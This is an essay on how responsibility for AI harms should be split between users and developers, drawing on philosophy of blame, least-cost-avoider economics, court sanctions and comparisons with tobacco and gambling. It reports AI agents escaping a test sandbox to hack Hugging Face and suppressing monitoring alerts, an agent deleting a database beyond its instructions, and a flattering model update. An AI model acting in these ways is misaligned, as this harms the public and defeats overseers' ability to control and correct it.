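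On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate, but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure leaves out much of what makes models capable and would be easy to game.

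The proposal would make developers responsible for limiting how powerful AI becomes and would require nothing of users. As an agreement among companies, it would have the same weakness as the alcohol industry's advertising codes unless a government could enforce it. It also concerns future systems with superhuman abilities. It would not determine whether a company must check a child's age or pay for a wrong answer about medicine, because today's chatbots can cause those harms without exceeding human abilities.

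## When it is fair to hold users responsible

Legislatures and courts are still deciding how to divide responsibility for AI harms between users and companies. A philosopher would first ask whether the user deserves blame, while an economist of law would ask who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. The two questions often have the same answer, but in some of the hardest cases they do not.

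### The conditions for blame

Blame requires both control and knowledge. Chatbot users control their questions and what they do with the answers, but not what the model writes.

The knowledge condition is more complicated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates it with an example in which John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. To deserve blame, John may need to have known what he was doing, what made it wrong, what the consequences might be, and that he could have done something else. If he thought the button was a light switch, he did not know he was starting a treadmill.

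But John's ignorance may be his own fault. If he ignored a sign above the button saying that it started the treadmill, most philosophers would not fully excuse him. A developer could argue that the notice under a chatbot's answers is a similar sign. The comparison is only partly right, because John's sign describes what the button does, whereas the notice does not tell users which answers are wrong. The notice gives users a reason to check important answers, but it does not make every error they miss their fault.

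Some philosophers think people are to blame for their ignorance only if they knew at some point that they were wrongly failing to inform themselves. That would excuse most people who trust a chatbot, since few consciously decide not to check its answers. Critics reply that a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy still seems to deserve blame, even though she never thought of the danger. Their view fits better with how people treat professionals, whose job includes remembering to check.

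### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi wrote *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), which Coleman's *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents* calls the most important book on the theory of injury law in 50 years. Calabresi argued that the law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. He therefore thought a loss should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost, because that party will then have a reason to do so.

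To illustrate the rule, suppose ten million people use a chatbot, and each faces a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harm that costs $1 million. About 100 of them will suffer it, at a total cost of $100 million. If all the users are vigilant, they prevent half of the harms, which saves $50 million. But vigilance takes each user $5 worth of time and trouble, which also adds up to $50 million.

The developer could instead install a filter for $8 million. The filter would prevent 60 harms, saving $60 million, but it would also refuse some harmless requests, and users would lose help worth $20 million. After the total cost of $28 million, the net gain is $32 million. The developer is the cheapest cost avoider, so it bears the loss under the rule.

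Once the filter is working, 40 harms remain. Asking every user to be vigilant as well would prevent 20 of them, saving $20 million but costing users $50 million.

| Measure (invented figures) | Total cost | Harms prevented | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance alone | $50 million | 50 | $0 |
| Filter alone | $28 million | 60 | $32 million gain |
| Filter and vigilance | $78 million | 80 | $2 million gain |
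| Weak filter alone | $28 million | 20 | $8 million loss |
| Weak filter and vigilance | $78 million | 60 | $18 million loss |

The weak filter in the table costs as much as the good one but prevents only 20 harms, so the developer should not install it. That does not make users the cheapest avoiders, because their vigilance still only breaks even. If vigilance cost each user $3, users would spend $30 million to save $50 million, and it would make sense to leave the loss with them. A company that wants to hold users responsible therefore has to show both that its own safeguards would achieve little and that users can protect themselves cheaply.

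Checking answers also benefits some users more than others. Suppose that 20 of the 40 harms left by the good filter fall on 500,000 people who ask about medicines. If only they check their answers, the checking costs $2.5 million and prevents ten harms that would have cost $10 million. A specific warning beside answers about medicines can therefore be worthwhile even when a general appeal to all users is not.

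Nobody has figures this neat for a real chatbot. *The Economics of Strict Liability* describes economist Mario Rizzo's objection that courts lack the information to identify who could avoid a harm at lower cost while technology keeps changing. He preferred to make whoever caused the harm pay, even if they had behaved reasonably. That is simpler when a harm has one obvious cause, but with AI the user's prompt and the developer's model are often both causes. A better response to the lack of information would be to make developers disclose how often their safeguards fail and how often they refuse harmless requests.

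### Where the two approaches disagree

The least-cost rule can place a loss on people who did nothing wrong, including victims. The women whose pictures X users altered with Grok could have avoided the harm at no financial cost by keeping their photographs offline. An economist could reasonably answer that withdrawing from public life is a heavy burden, especially if every woman has to do it. But most people would say the women had no duty to take that precaution, even if it had been the least burdensome way to prevent the harm.

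The conditions for blame have the opposite weakness, because the person who meets them may be someone the law cannot reach or influence. It may also be that no one meets them, which leaves nobody with a reason to prevent the next harm. It makes sense to use blame to decide whether to condemn or punish a user, and cost to decide who should maintain a safeguard, as long as the cost test does not place demands on innocent victims.

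### A fraudster

A man who clones a stranger's voice with AI and phones her family to demand a ransom is plainly to blame, because he knows what he is doing and could stop. He could also prevent the harm without giving up anything the law should protect. But liability will not deter him if he expects to escape it, so someone else must take precautions.

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave mock jurors a similar story about a fake kidnapping. Mrs V's TikTok videos had made the voice cloning possible, and the scam succeeded because Mr V failed to check whether the kidnapping was real. Checking would have taken little effort, but people who think someone they love is in danger find it hard to remember to check. The company that supplies the voice generator can act calmly and in advance, for example by requiring proof that the speaker consents.

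If the fraudster forges that proof, the company has a much better defence. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that when a user deliberately gets around reasonable and robust safeguards, the resulting harm can fall outside the developer's liability. It adds that this defence is not absolute, and would treat developers as knowing about any risk identified in their own logs or internal assessments. Under that standard, a company that had ignored repeated reports of forged consent could not claim that the next forgery was unforeseeable.

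### A lawyer who files invented citations

Lawyers who cite nonexistent cases are among the easiest users to hold responsible. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, Judge John Bush (2026), writing for a federal appeals court, listed more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations in two Tennessee lawyers' briefs. He wrote that no filing should contain a citation the lawyer has not "read and verified", whether it came from AI or anywhere else. The court fined each lawyer $15,000 and made them pay their opponents' legal fees for the appeal and double costs, according to LawNext's *Sixth Circuit slaps steep sanctions on two lawyers for fake citations* (2026). The court did not expressly find that the lawyers had used AI. It did not need to, because lawyers have the same duty to read a case wherever they found it.

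The court could award costs even if the lawyers had made their mistakes innocently, but it could fine them only if they had acted in bad faith. When it asked them for an explanation, they attacked the order as invalid, and the court relied partly on that response as evidence of bad faith. Lawyers also find it increasingly hard to plead ignorance. Their duty of competence includes understanding the risks of the technology they use, as NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) explains, and invented citations are now a well-known risk.

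Judges differ on how much control a lawyer must have had over a brief to be penalized for its AI errors. In Delaware, a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, a local lawyer, said he had received the brief at the last minute. An Oregon judge was stricter in a case where three briefs cited 15 nonexistent cases. ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors* reports that the local lawyer had to pay $14,000 of the roughly $110,000 total, although he said he had not written, reviewed or signed the briefs.

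Concealment makes the penalties worse. In November 2026, Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a lawyer who had cited four invented cases (Court News Ohio, *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations*, 2026). When a federal court asked her for copies, she sent 1,395 pages of other cases, and she did not admit using AI until the judge questioned her. She was also suspended for neglecting clients, so the case does not show what the penalty would be for invented citations alone. The European Court of Human Rights has banned a Romanian lawyer over an error-filled submission prepared with AI (So, *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use*, 2026).

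The least-cost rule also makes the lawyer responsible, since checking a citation is quick. But developers can reduce the problem too. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) profiles Damien Charlotin, who has recorded 2,334 cases involving material invented by AI. His quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third, which he largely attributes to better models and tools. If he is right, product changes reduced the number of cases, which three years of fines had not done.

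People with neither a lawyer nor legal training, by contrast, may not know where to check the citations an AI gives them. The Oregon State Bar's general counsel said that people who file invented citations often do not know the AI made them up (OPB, *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations*, 2026). An insurer, Nippon Life, is suing OpenAI over filings that a woman allegedly prepared with ChatGPT after settling a disability claim. The court must consider whether such help is unauthorised legal practice and whether OpenAI is liable for it (Kalish, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, 2026). The insurer says the woman's own lawyer had told her that she could not reopen the claim. If so, she knew more than many people who represent themselves, and it would be fairer to hold her responsible for trying to reopen it.

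### A teenager in crisis

The case for holding users responsible is weakest when the user is a teenager thinking about suicide, who may be unable to step back from a conversation and judge it, however hard they try. Even a teenager who disguises his purpose to get past a safeguard, as OpenAI says Adam Raine did, may be acting from the same distress that the safeguard is meant to detect.

*The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) compares chatbots with novels and video games. Its title refers to Goethe's 1774 novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, which people linked to suicides among young men. Goethe could not see how individual readers were reacting or change the copies they already owned. A chatbot company has less control over the words than a novelist, because the user helps create the conversation, but it can monitor conversations and change the product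 afterwards. The paper concludes that the company is morally responsible for kinds of harm it can foresee and reduce, even if it cannot predict a particular reply.

They also argue that companies weaken the capacities that users need to protect themselves. Their example is a chatbot that tells a user it missed them after a day without messages. Most users can treat this as make-believe, but children and teenagers are more likely to mistake it for a real relationship. A company that designs a chatbot to seem like a friend has a poor case for blaming a 14-year-old who relies on it as one.

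The argument does not establish that a chatbot caused any particular death, and it depends on how well companies can recognise danger. Voinea and colleagues admit that monitoring software struggles with sarcasm and context. Parents may notice things the company cannot, and they have duties too. But late at night the chatbot company may be the only party able to see what the teenager is writing, so it can prevent at least some of the harm at the lowest cost.

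### An agent that goes beyond its instructions

A programmer whose AI agent deletes a database while tidying up a project is like John, who thought he was turning on a light. The programmer is not directly to blame for the deletion, because he neither ordered nor expected it. But he may be to blame for what he did beforehand, such as giving the agent access to the only copy of the data when he knew that agents sometimes make destructive mistakes.

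Blame alone would be a bad basis for liability here. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that the people who design and operate agents could use the agents' autonomy as an excuse, and that operators could even avoid liability by failing to control their agents. Under the least-cost rule, both sides have precautions to take. The programmer can keep a backup and limit the agent's access, and the developer can make every copy of the agent ask before it deletes anything. If the programmer turns off that confirmation after being clearly told of the danger, he becomes much more responsible for the result.

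Ordinary people may divide the blame differently. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to judge two of four AI accidents each, including one about lost data, and 36 per cent of them assigned some fault to the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked the participants to divide the fault again. In between 27 and 73 per cent of the cases where participants had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers measured it, the AI's share moved to the user or the victim. The participants read short descriptions online and did not deliberate as a jury would, but the result suggests that users can bear the blame for an AI system's mistakes even when nobody has argued that they should.

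### The case for leaving adults alone

Safeguards can deny adults information they need. A woman who wants to know whether two medicines are safe together, or how to leave a violent husband without his noticing, may have nobody else to ask at night. If a chatbot refuses, she may turn to a worse source or go without an answer. Refusals are hardest on people who cannot afford a doctor or a lawyer. Some people also object to safeguards on principle, because they believe adults are entitled to take risks with their own lives.

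Monitoring private conversations also causes harm, because the records a company keeps can leak or end up in court. People who know this may stop asking about what they find most shameful, including thoughts of suicide.

Strict liability could encourage too many refusals, because the developer would pay for injuries but not for most of the help that users lose. In the invented example, suppose the developer could tighten its filter for another $1 million. The tighter filter would prevent ten more harms but refuse harmless requests worth $30 million to users. Society would lose $31 million to avoid $10 million in harm. Unless the refusals drove away many customers, a developer liable for every injury would still tighten the filter, because it would spend $1 million to avoid paying $10 million.

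The developer might even close the service. With the original filter, the remaining 40 harms cost $4 per user. If the chatbot is free and earns $3 per user from advertising, a developer that must pay for all those harms loses money, even if the average user values the service at $50. Companies can raise prices instead. Most people who value the chatbot at $50 would presumably pay $4, but those with the least money might lose access. The Federalist Society's *Best Cost Avoider* points out that fear of liability can also lead to excessive spending on safety, which consumers then pay for.

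These are strong arguments against crude filters and unlimited liability, but they do not apply to every safeguard. The woman who asked about two medicines loses nothing if the answer is more accurate or links to its source, and users lose nothing from a setting that stops an agent deleting files without permission. The argument from freedom also covers only risks that users knowingly choose, and a wrong dose is not one of them.

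Lawmakers can reduce the danger of losing useful services by making developers pay only when they have been careless. That rule has a drawback, which the economist Steven Shavell analysed in *Strict Liability Versus Negligence*. A company that takes proper care does not pay for the accidents that still happen, so it has too little reason to limit the activity that causes them. A careful developer might, for example, promote its chatbot to people for whom even a well-designed version does more harm than good. People injured despite the developer's care would also have to bear their own losses.

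The privacy objection to monitoring has no complete answer. Software can check each message without storing it, but it will then miss a person who splits a dangerous request into ten harmless-looking questions. The worked example puts a value on wrongful refusals, and one could do the same for lost privacy, but people who regard privacy as a right will reject the calculation. Legislatures are better placed than companies to settle that disagreement because the people affected can vote legislators out.

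### Why the user's share does not shrink the developer's duty

Under comparative fault, shares of blame add up to 100 per cent, so a larger share for the user means a smaller share for the company. Duties don't have to add up to a fixed total, so a user's duty need not reduce the company's. In the Oregon winery case, the judge thought the client had probably used AI to draft the briefs herself and said she shared the responsibility. Her lawyers still had to pay, because it was their job to check the briefs, whoever had written them.

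The invented figures support the same conclusion. If every user is vigilant, 50 harms remain. A filter that still catches 60 per cent of them prevents 30, which saves $30 million at a cost of $28 million. The filter is therefore worth installing even when every user is careful, and worth much more when users are not.

Dividing fault can still leave a victim without full compensation. Suppose a jury assigns 70 per cent of a $100,000 loss to a fraudster who has disappeared and 30 per cent to a careless AI company. If each pays only its own share, the victim receives $30,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole sum from the company, which must then try to recover the fraudster's share. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this rule for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. It protects victims well, but it could make a company that was 1 per cent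 at fault pay for almost the entire loss.

### When a developer has done enough

No developer could meet a duty to prevent every harm. *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort* (1998) credits an American judge, Learned Hand, with the first explicit use of cost-benefit reasoning to decide who was liable for an accident. Under Hand's approach, a party is careless if it omits a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. In the invented example, a developer is careless if it leaves out the original filter, but not if it declines to tighten that filter, even though 40 people still get hurt.

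Voinea and colleagues also ask for reasonable steps rather than perfect safety. They say developers should test for foreseeable failures before release, watch for new ones afterwards and correct them. If a companion chatbot keeps causing grave harm despite serious efforts to fix it, they think the company may have to restrict or withdraw it.

A clear warning might shift responsibility to the user when the event that causes harm is rare and predictable. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) gives the example of an otherwise sound product that causes damage only if someone rolls the same number five times in a row. Chatbot errors are seldom like this, because users cannot tell from an answer that an error has occurred. Developers also remain responsible even though they did not choose the words in a particular answer, because they chose the process that produced those words. According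 to the paper, this makes their responsibility a matter of degree.

What counts as enough protection will change as the technology improves. A developer is right to leave out a filter that refuses so many harmless requests that it does more harm than good. But leaving it out may become careless if a new version makes half as many mistakes at the same price, so developers have to reassess these decisions for as long as they offer the product.

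## Where AI products resemble tobacco, alcohol and gambling, and where they differ

A developer can keep improving a chatbot's safeguards as long as it runs the service, but a cigarette maker cannot change a packet it has already sold. Such differences matter because critics use the history of tobacco, alcohol and gambling to predict how AI developers will behave and to argue for stricter laws. Some features of AI products support the comparison, others undermine it, and a few suggest that developers owe their users more than the older industries did.

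### Growth that depends on use

Tobacco and alcohol companies earn more when customers consume more, and betting companies earn more when customers lose more. An AI developer's incentives are less simple. Someone with a $20 monthly chatbot subscription pays the same however often they use it, and the company has to pay for the computing power behind every answer, so the heaviest users may be the least profitable. But people who use a service every day are probably more likely to keep paying for it, and a free service that sells advertising earns more the longer people spend on it.

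Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an investigation for *The New York Times*. They reported that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure of ChatGPT's success. That October Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. The company says that it aims for "healthy engagement" and that people return because ChatGPT is useful. Many do return for that reason, but a count of returning users also includes anyone who wants to stop and can't.

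The excessively flattering update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows how measuring user engagement can affect design. Engineers had made many versions of the model and tested the best few on some users. Users preferred a version called HH internally and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH prolonged conversations and validated what people said too readily. OpenAI released it anyway, then decided two days later to withdraw it. Staff found that they had given too much weit in training to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI later wrote that, besides flattering people, the update had fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

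A model trained on what users like can learn to flatter them without anyone intending it, so none of this shows that OpenAI set out to make people dependent. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight states that sued in October 2026 cite the flattery and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was manipulating users to build dependency. OpenAI's response to the flattery gives the states some support, because it went back to a March version that was also too flattering rather than lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. It released a less flattering model, GPT-5, in August.

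Companion apps offer clearer examples of design that plays on attachment. In 2025, Character.AI told users who tried to delete their accounts that they would lose their characters, their chats and "the love that we shared" (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*). The company chose that wording, whereas training may make a chatbot flatter people without the developer intending it.

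### Evidence on compulsive chatbot use

Chatbot addiction is not an established diagnosis, and Shen and colleagues say that researchers have not agreed on how to define it. By contrast, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases includes gaming disorder, in which people lose control of their playing and continue despite the damage, typically for at least a year. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, describes several scales for measuring chatbot dependence. These scales draw on different theories, so surveys using different scales could report very different rates for the same group of people. Some critics doubt the condition exists, because they see too little evidence that chatbot use damages people's lives.

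Shen and colleagues try to answer those critics with 334 posts and comments from 14 Reddit forums, written between ChatGPT's release and April 2025. People described conflicts with other parts of their lives and relapses after trying to stop, which are also signs of other behavioural addictions. The researchers sorted the cases into three types: escape into roleplay, attachment to an artificial companion, and endless pursuit of information. A rule against romantic chatbots would do little for people with the third type. The researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "addiction" and "hooked", and had only the writers' own accounts. Their findings therefore illustrate how people who report compulsive use experience it, but can't be used to estimate how common it is. Shen and colleagues call the cases relatively rare.

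In larger studies, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Most likely, heavy use made people lonelier and lonely people used ChatGPT more, both to some extent. The safety researchers considered prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. A fuller copy of the *Times* investigation, MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reports that the idea lapsed for months, and that some staff thought the study too small and not rigorous enough. Those doubts were reasonable, but a break reminder did not need strong evidence because it is inexpensive and easy to remove.

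After August 2025 OpenAI also examined a sample of conversations. It estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. These estimates rely on the company's own classifications and do not measure how many people had such signs because of ChatGPT, since some would have been psychotic anyway. The *Times* found nearly 50 people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom went to hospital and three of whom died. The total is probably far higher, because journalists can find only the cases that come to their attention. Their count also does not measure how often ChatGPT was the cause.

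*If AI Is Addictive, Where Does The Responsibility Lie* (2026), a researcher's commentary in Claims Journal, says there is strong evidence that AI has addictive properties, though it accepts that medicine does not formally recognise AI as addictive. The user studies described here do not support such a firm claim. Nicotine makes a large share of regular smokers dependent, and nothing in this research suggests that chatbots do the same to regular users. The evidence does give developers good reason to test for flattery before a release and to look for users who are struggling.

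### Young users and a harmed minority

Most countries prohibit selling cigarettes or alcohol to children or taking their bets, so businesses in those industries that serve children are usually breaking the law. AI developers openly accept many teenagers as users, and OpenAI has built a version of ChatGPT for them. This strengthens the developer's duty, because a company that invites 13-year-olds to use its product has to design it for them. A ban for teenagers is also harder to justify, because they can learn chemistry from a chatbot and get no comparable benefit from a cigarette.

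Severe harm from alcohol and gambling falls mostly on a minority, and the companies have used this to argue against rules that affect everyone. Altman has described ChatGPT's risks similarly, writing that serious problems can arise for "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Mental health professionals told the *Times* that this may understate the danger, because 5 to 15 per cent of people may be prone to delusional thinking. Both figures could be accurate, because theirs covers people who might be vulnerable, while OpenAI's covers users who showed signs of illness in the conversations it sampled.

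AI developers differ from gambling and alcohol companies in two important ways. Someone with a gambling problem may lose a lot of money to a bookmaker, which gives the bookmaker a reason to keep taking their bets. No published evidence shows that users in a mental health crisis are unusually valuable to OpenAI. Developers are also better able to protect the minority of users at risk without restricting everyone else. A brewery that recommends targeted help does not know which of its customers need it, but a chatbot company can often tell from the conversation. A developer's argument for targeted measures is therefore more convincing than a brewery's, provided the developer carries them out.

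### Useful products and ordinary use

Cigarettes harm people who use them as intended, whereas most people who use a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet or plan a meal come to no obvious harm. Chatbots can also help some of the people they put at risk. In October 2025, psychiatrists at Stanford University and Common Sense Media compared GPT-5 with the model it replaced. GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems, and often gave advice suited to the person's condition where the older model only recommended a crisis line. However, GPT-5 still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

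These benefits are a strong argument against discouraging all chatbot use the way governments discourage smoking, by taxing cigarettes and restricting where people can smoke. They are a much weaker argument against safeguards. Cars are also extremely useful, but that doesn't excuse manufacturers from fitting seat belts.

It is also too early to conclude that ordinary use is safe. Lung cancer usually appears decades after a person starts smoking, and ChatGPT is four years old. The October suits mention harm to critical thinking. If that harm exists, it would be slow and widespread, and a month-long study cannot rule it out.

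Many people harmed through AI never used the product. Tobacco, alcohol and gambling also harm non-users, including people made ill by other people's smoke or killed by drunk drivers. But drunk drivers seldom mean to hurt anyone, while many of the non-users harmed through AI are victims of someone who deliberately used a chatbot against them, which puts more of the blame on the user.

In September 2026 British Columbia sued OpenAI in California over a mass shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge. The province alleges that the company had flagged ChatGPT conversations linked to the attack and failed to warn the police (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). Other suits allege that staff recommended alerting the police and that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles its politics and public policy, overruled them. OpenAI denies this (Bond, *New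 lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). If staff did make that recommendation, a court will want to know why the company rejected it. Doubt about whether the threat was real would be a much better reason than concern about publicity.

### Warnings of catastrophe

The clearest difference between the industries seems to be that tobacco companies spent years denying that their product was dangerous, while leading AI developers say that theirs could one day threaten humanity. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

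Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making, thinks the AI industry's warnings about existential risk serve the same purpose as the tobacco companies' denials. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) starts with a meeting at New York's Plaza Hotel in December 1953, where cigarette executives decided to respond to the evidence on smoking by asking for more research. In an addiction trial in early 2026, experts for Meta and YouTube similarly argued that the evidence against their products was too weak. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives avoid regulation in a different way, by talking about the end of civilisation to make discrimination and deepfakes seem minor and to present themselves as the only people who can control the technology.

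Kayser-Bril's main evidence is that governments' worries changed. He says an American government document from 2016 and a European Commission one from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. By September 2023, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the words of the May statement, and she then praised American companies' voluntary rules. Kayser-Bril also points out that none of the executives who called for a pause in AI development in March 2023, including Elon Musk, paused development at their own companies.

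The timing is suggestive, but the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 gave politicians a separate reason to reconsider AI. Researchers with no commercial interest in AI had also worried about losing control of it long before these companies existed. If the warnings were meant to prevent regulation, they have partly backfired, since the EU, California and Illinois have now passed laws on serious risks from the most powerful models.

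Kayser-Bril's argument is more persuasive about where the warnings direct attention. A developer can sincerely support a law on catastrophic risks and still fight a family's suit over one death, because it can warn about future systems without admitting anything about what its chatbot did last year. Tobacco companies denied harming their existing customers, so the fair comparison is with what AI developers say about harm to their current users. The record is mixed. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death, but it has also published estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis or unhealthy attachment, whereas cigarette companies in the 1950s published nothing comparable about lung disease among their customers.

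### What the company can see and change

The company that runs a chatbot can change it for every user at once. OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT more flattering and withdrew it within days, without users having to do anything. More recently, OpenAI gave ChatGPT short summaries of safety-related context in sensitive conversations. In its own tests, safe responses improved by 52 per cent in cases involving harm to others and by 39 per cent in those involving suicide and self-harm. Without the starting rates, readers cannot tell how many unsafe responses remained. OpenAI also found that ordinary conversations were about as good as before, which suggests that at least some protections barely worsen the chatbot for other users.

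This power also increases the damage a mistake can do. A faulty update can reach hundreds of millions of people in a weekend, and they cannot refuse it, whereas a faulty batch of whisky reaches only the people who buy it.

Developers can also see what people do with the product. OpenAI scans text, images and audio in real time, and its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* describes technical systems that help enforce its usage policies. If the company detects someone planning to hurt others, a small team reviews the conversation and can ban the account, according to its *Helping people when they need it most*. OpenAI has also used AI to review millions of conversations for bad behaviour by its own models, and reports that some problems seemed imperceptible to the people in the conversation. That finding weakens any argument that users should have protected themselves.

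A company can have this information without using it. The *Times* reported that in early 2025 OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse material, but not for signs of suicide or distress. The Raine family alleges that the company's software was scoring their son's messages for self-harm during those months. Both can be true, because software can score messages without anyone reviewing the scores.

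Close monitoring also reduces the privacy of users who are not at risk. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI had misled them about privacy because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of chats, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. OpenAI therefore faces lawsuits both for reading conversations and for failing to act on them. It could reduce the conflict by telling users plainly who may read which chats, and by having people review only those in which software has found a serious danger.

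Online gambling companies already have much of this power. They can change a game overnight, record every deposit and bet, and close an account. Britain requires them to monitor customers for signs of harm and act on what they find, so this kind of duty is not new. Betting records are easier to interpret than chatbot conversations, because a company can set a limit on losses and intervene when a customer passes it. But conversations can reveal much more, since users may explain why they are doing something.

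Unlike a drink or a slot machine, a chatbot can also answer a user's doubts about continuing, in terms suited to that person. Voinea and colleagues explain chatbots' influence with the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe. People who read a sad novel know that the characters do not exist, but cry anyway. Similarly, a woman who had set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend said she did not believe he was real, but "the effects that he has on my life are real". If the theory is right, what a chatbot writes can influence even sensible users.

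The same theory gives users a larger part in what happens. The woman had chosen her companion's personality, and each of her messages shaped the next reply, whereas drinkers do not help make what they drink. But the company still decides which subjects are off limits and how the chatbot responds when a story turns towards self-harm.

Much of this control ends when a developer releases an open-weight model, as the table shows.

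| Product | Can the maker change it after sale or release? | Can the maker see how people use it? | Can the maker stop someone using it? | Does it produce words? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes and bottled alcohol | No | No | No | No |
| Online gambling | Yes | Yes, through bets and deposits | Yes | Only fixed messages |
| Hosted chatbot | Yes | Yes, through conversations | Yes | Yes |
| Open-weight model run by someone else | Only in later versions | No | Not in practice | Yes |

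After releasing an open-weight model, a developer is in much the same position as a distiller that has sold its product, except that the model still writes the answers. It would be unfair to blame the developer for failing to notice a suicidal user when the model is running on someone else's computer. The developer's main chance to prevent harm comes before release, so testing the model and deciding whether to release it matter more. A company that builds a public app on the model can see how people use the app and change how it works, and should take on the duties that go with that power.

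### A break-in with no customer involved

In July 2026 OpenAI announced that AI agents it was testing had escaped from an environment that should have been isolated and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had built the agents, chosen the test and set up the environment, and no customer had asked for this or misused anything.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The complaint accuses the company of knowingly testing the technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (AFP, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*). Bonta called the Hugging Face hack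 "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged practices.

The suit calls OpenAI a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms the community. States and cities made the same claim against opioid makers, with mixed results. But the Hugging Face attack is more like a leak from a chemical plant than the sale of opioids, because the harm comes from how a company runs its own operations and reaches people who bought nothing. Neither the misuse defence nor an appeal to adults' freedom to choose applies in such a case.

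An OpenAI spokesperson said that the suit singled the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and that since the attack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The company did not try to blame a user. A problem shared across the industry may well need an industry-wide rule, but that does not show that OpenAI's precautions were good enough. The court will have to examine what the company knew before the test.

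OpenAI's openness about the attack also compares well with the tobacco companies' record. Bonta says the company's lack of transparency hides the full extent of the danger. But he relies partly on OpenAI's own publications, including a report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. A company that publishes such findings gives its opponents evidence, so courts and regulators should be careful not to make it safer for companies to withhold them.

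The case is limited evidence about companies shifting blame to users, because OpenAI had no user to blame. It matters because it makes users' responsibility a less complete answer to the risks of AI. If agents can cause serious harm during a company's own tests, some of the danger exists before any customer signs up, and no contract or warning can make customers responsible for it.

### A shared strategy, or the same incentives?

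Critics who say that AI developers follow the tobacco "playbook" may mean only that the two industries say similar things, which public statements and court filings are enough to show in some cases. But the word usually implies the more serious charge that executives know their product causes harm and blame customers to avoid dealing with it. Proving that would require evidence of what the executives knew and why they blamed customers. Showing that developers copied the tobacco companies would also require evidence of a connection, such as a shared adviser or a memo that discusses the earlier campaign.

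Good evidence of this kind exists for tobacco because lawsuits and leaks made many internal documents public, including the lawyers' advice from the 1980s to put the smoker on trial. Most of these documents came out decades after the companies began to deny that smoking was dangerous, so it would be unreasonable to expect a similar archive on AI already.

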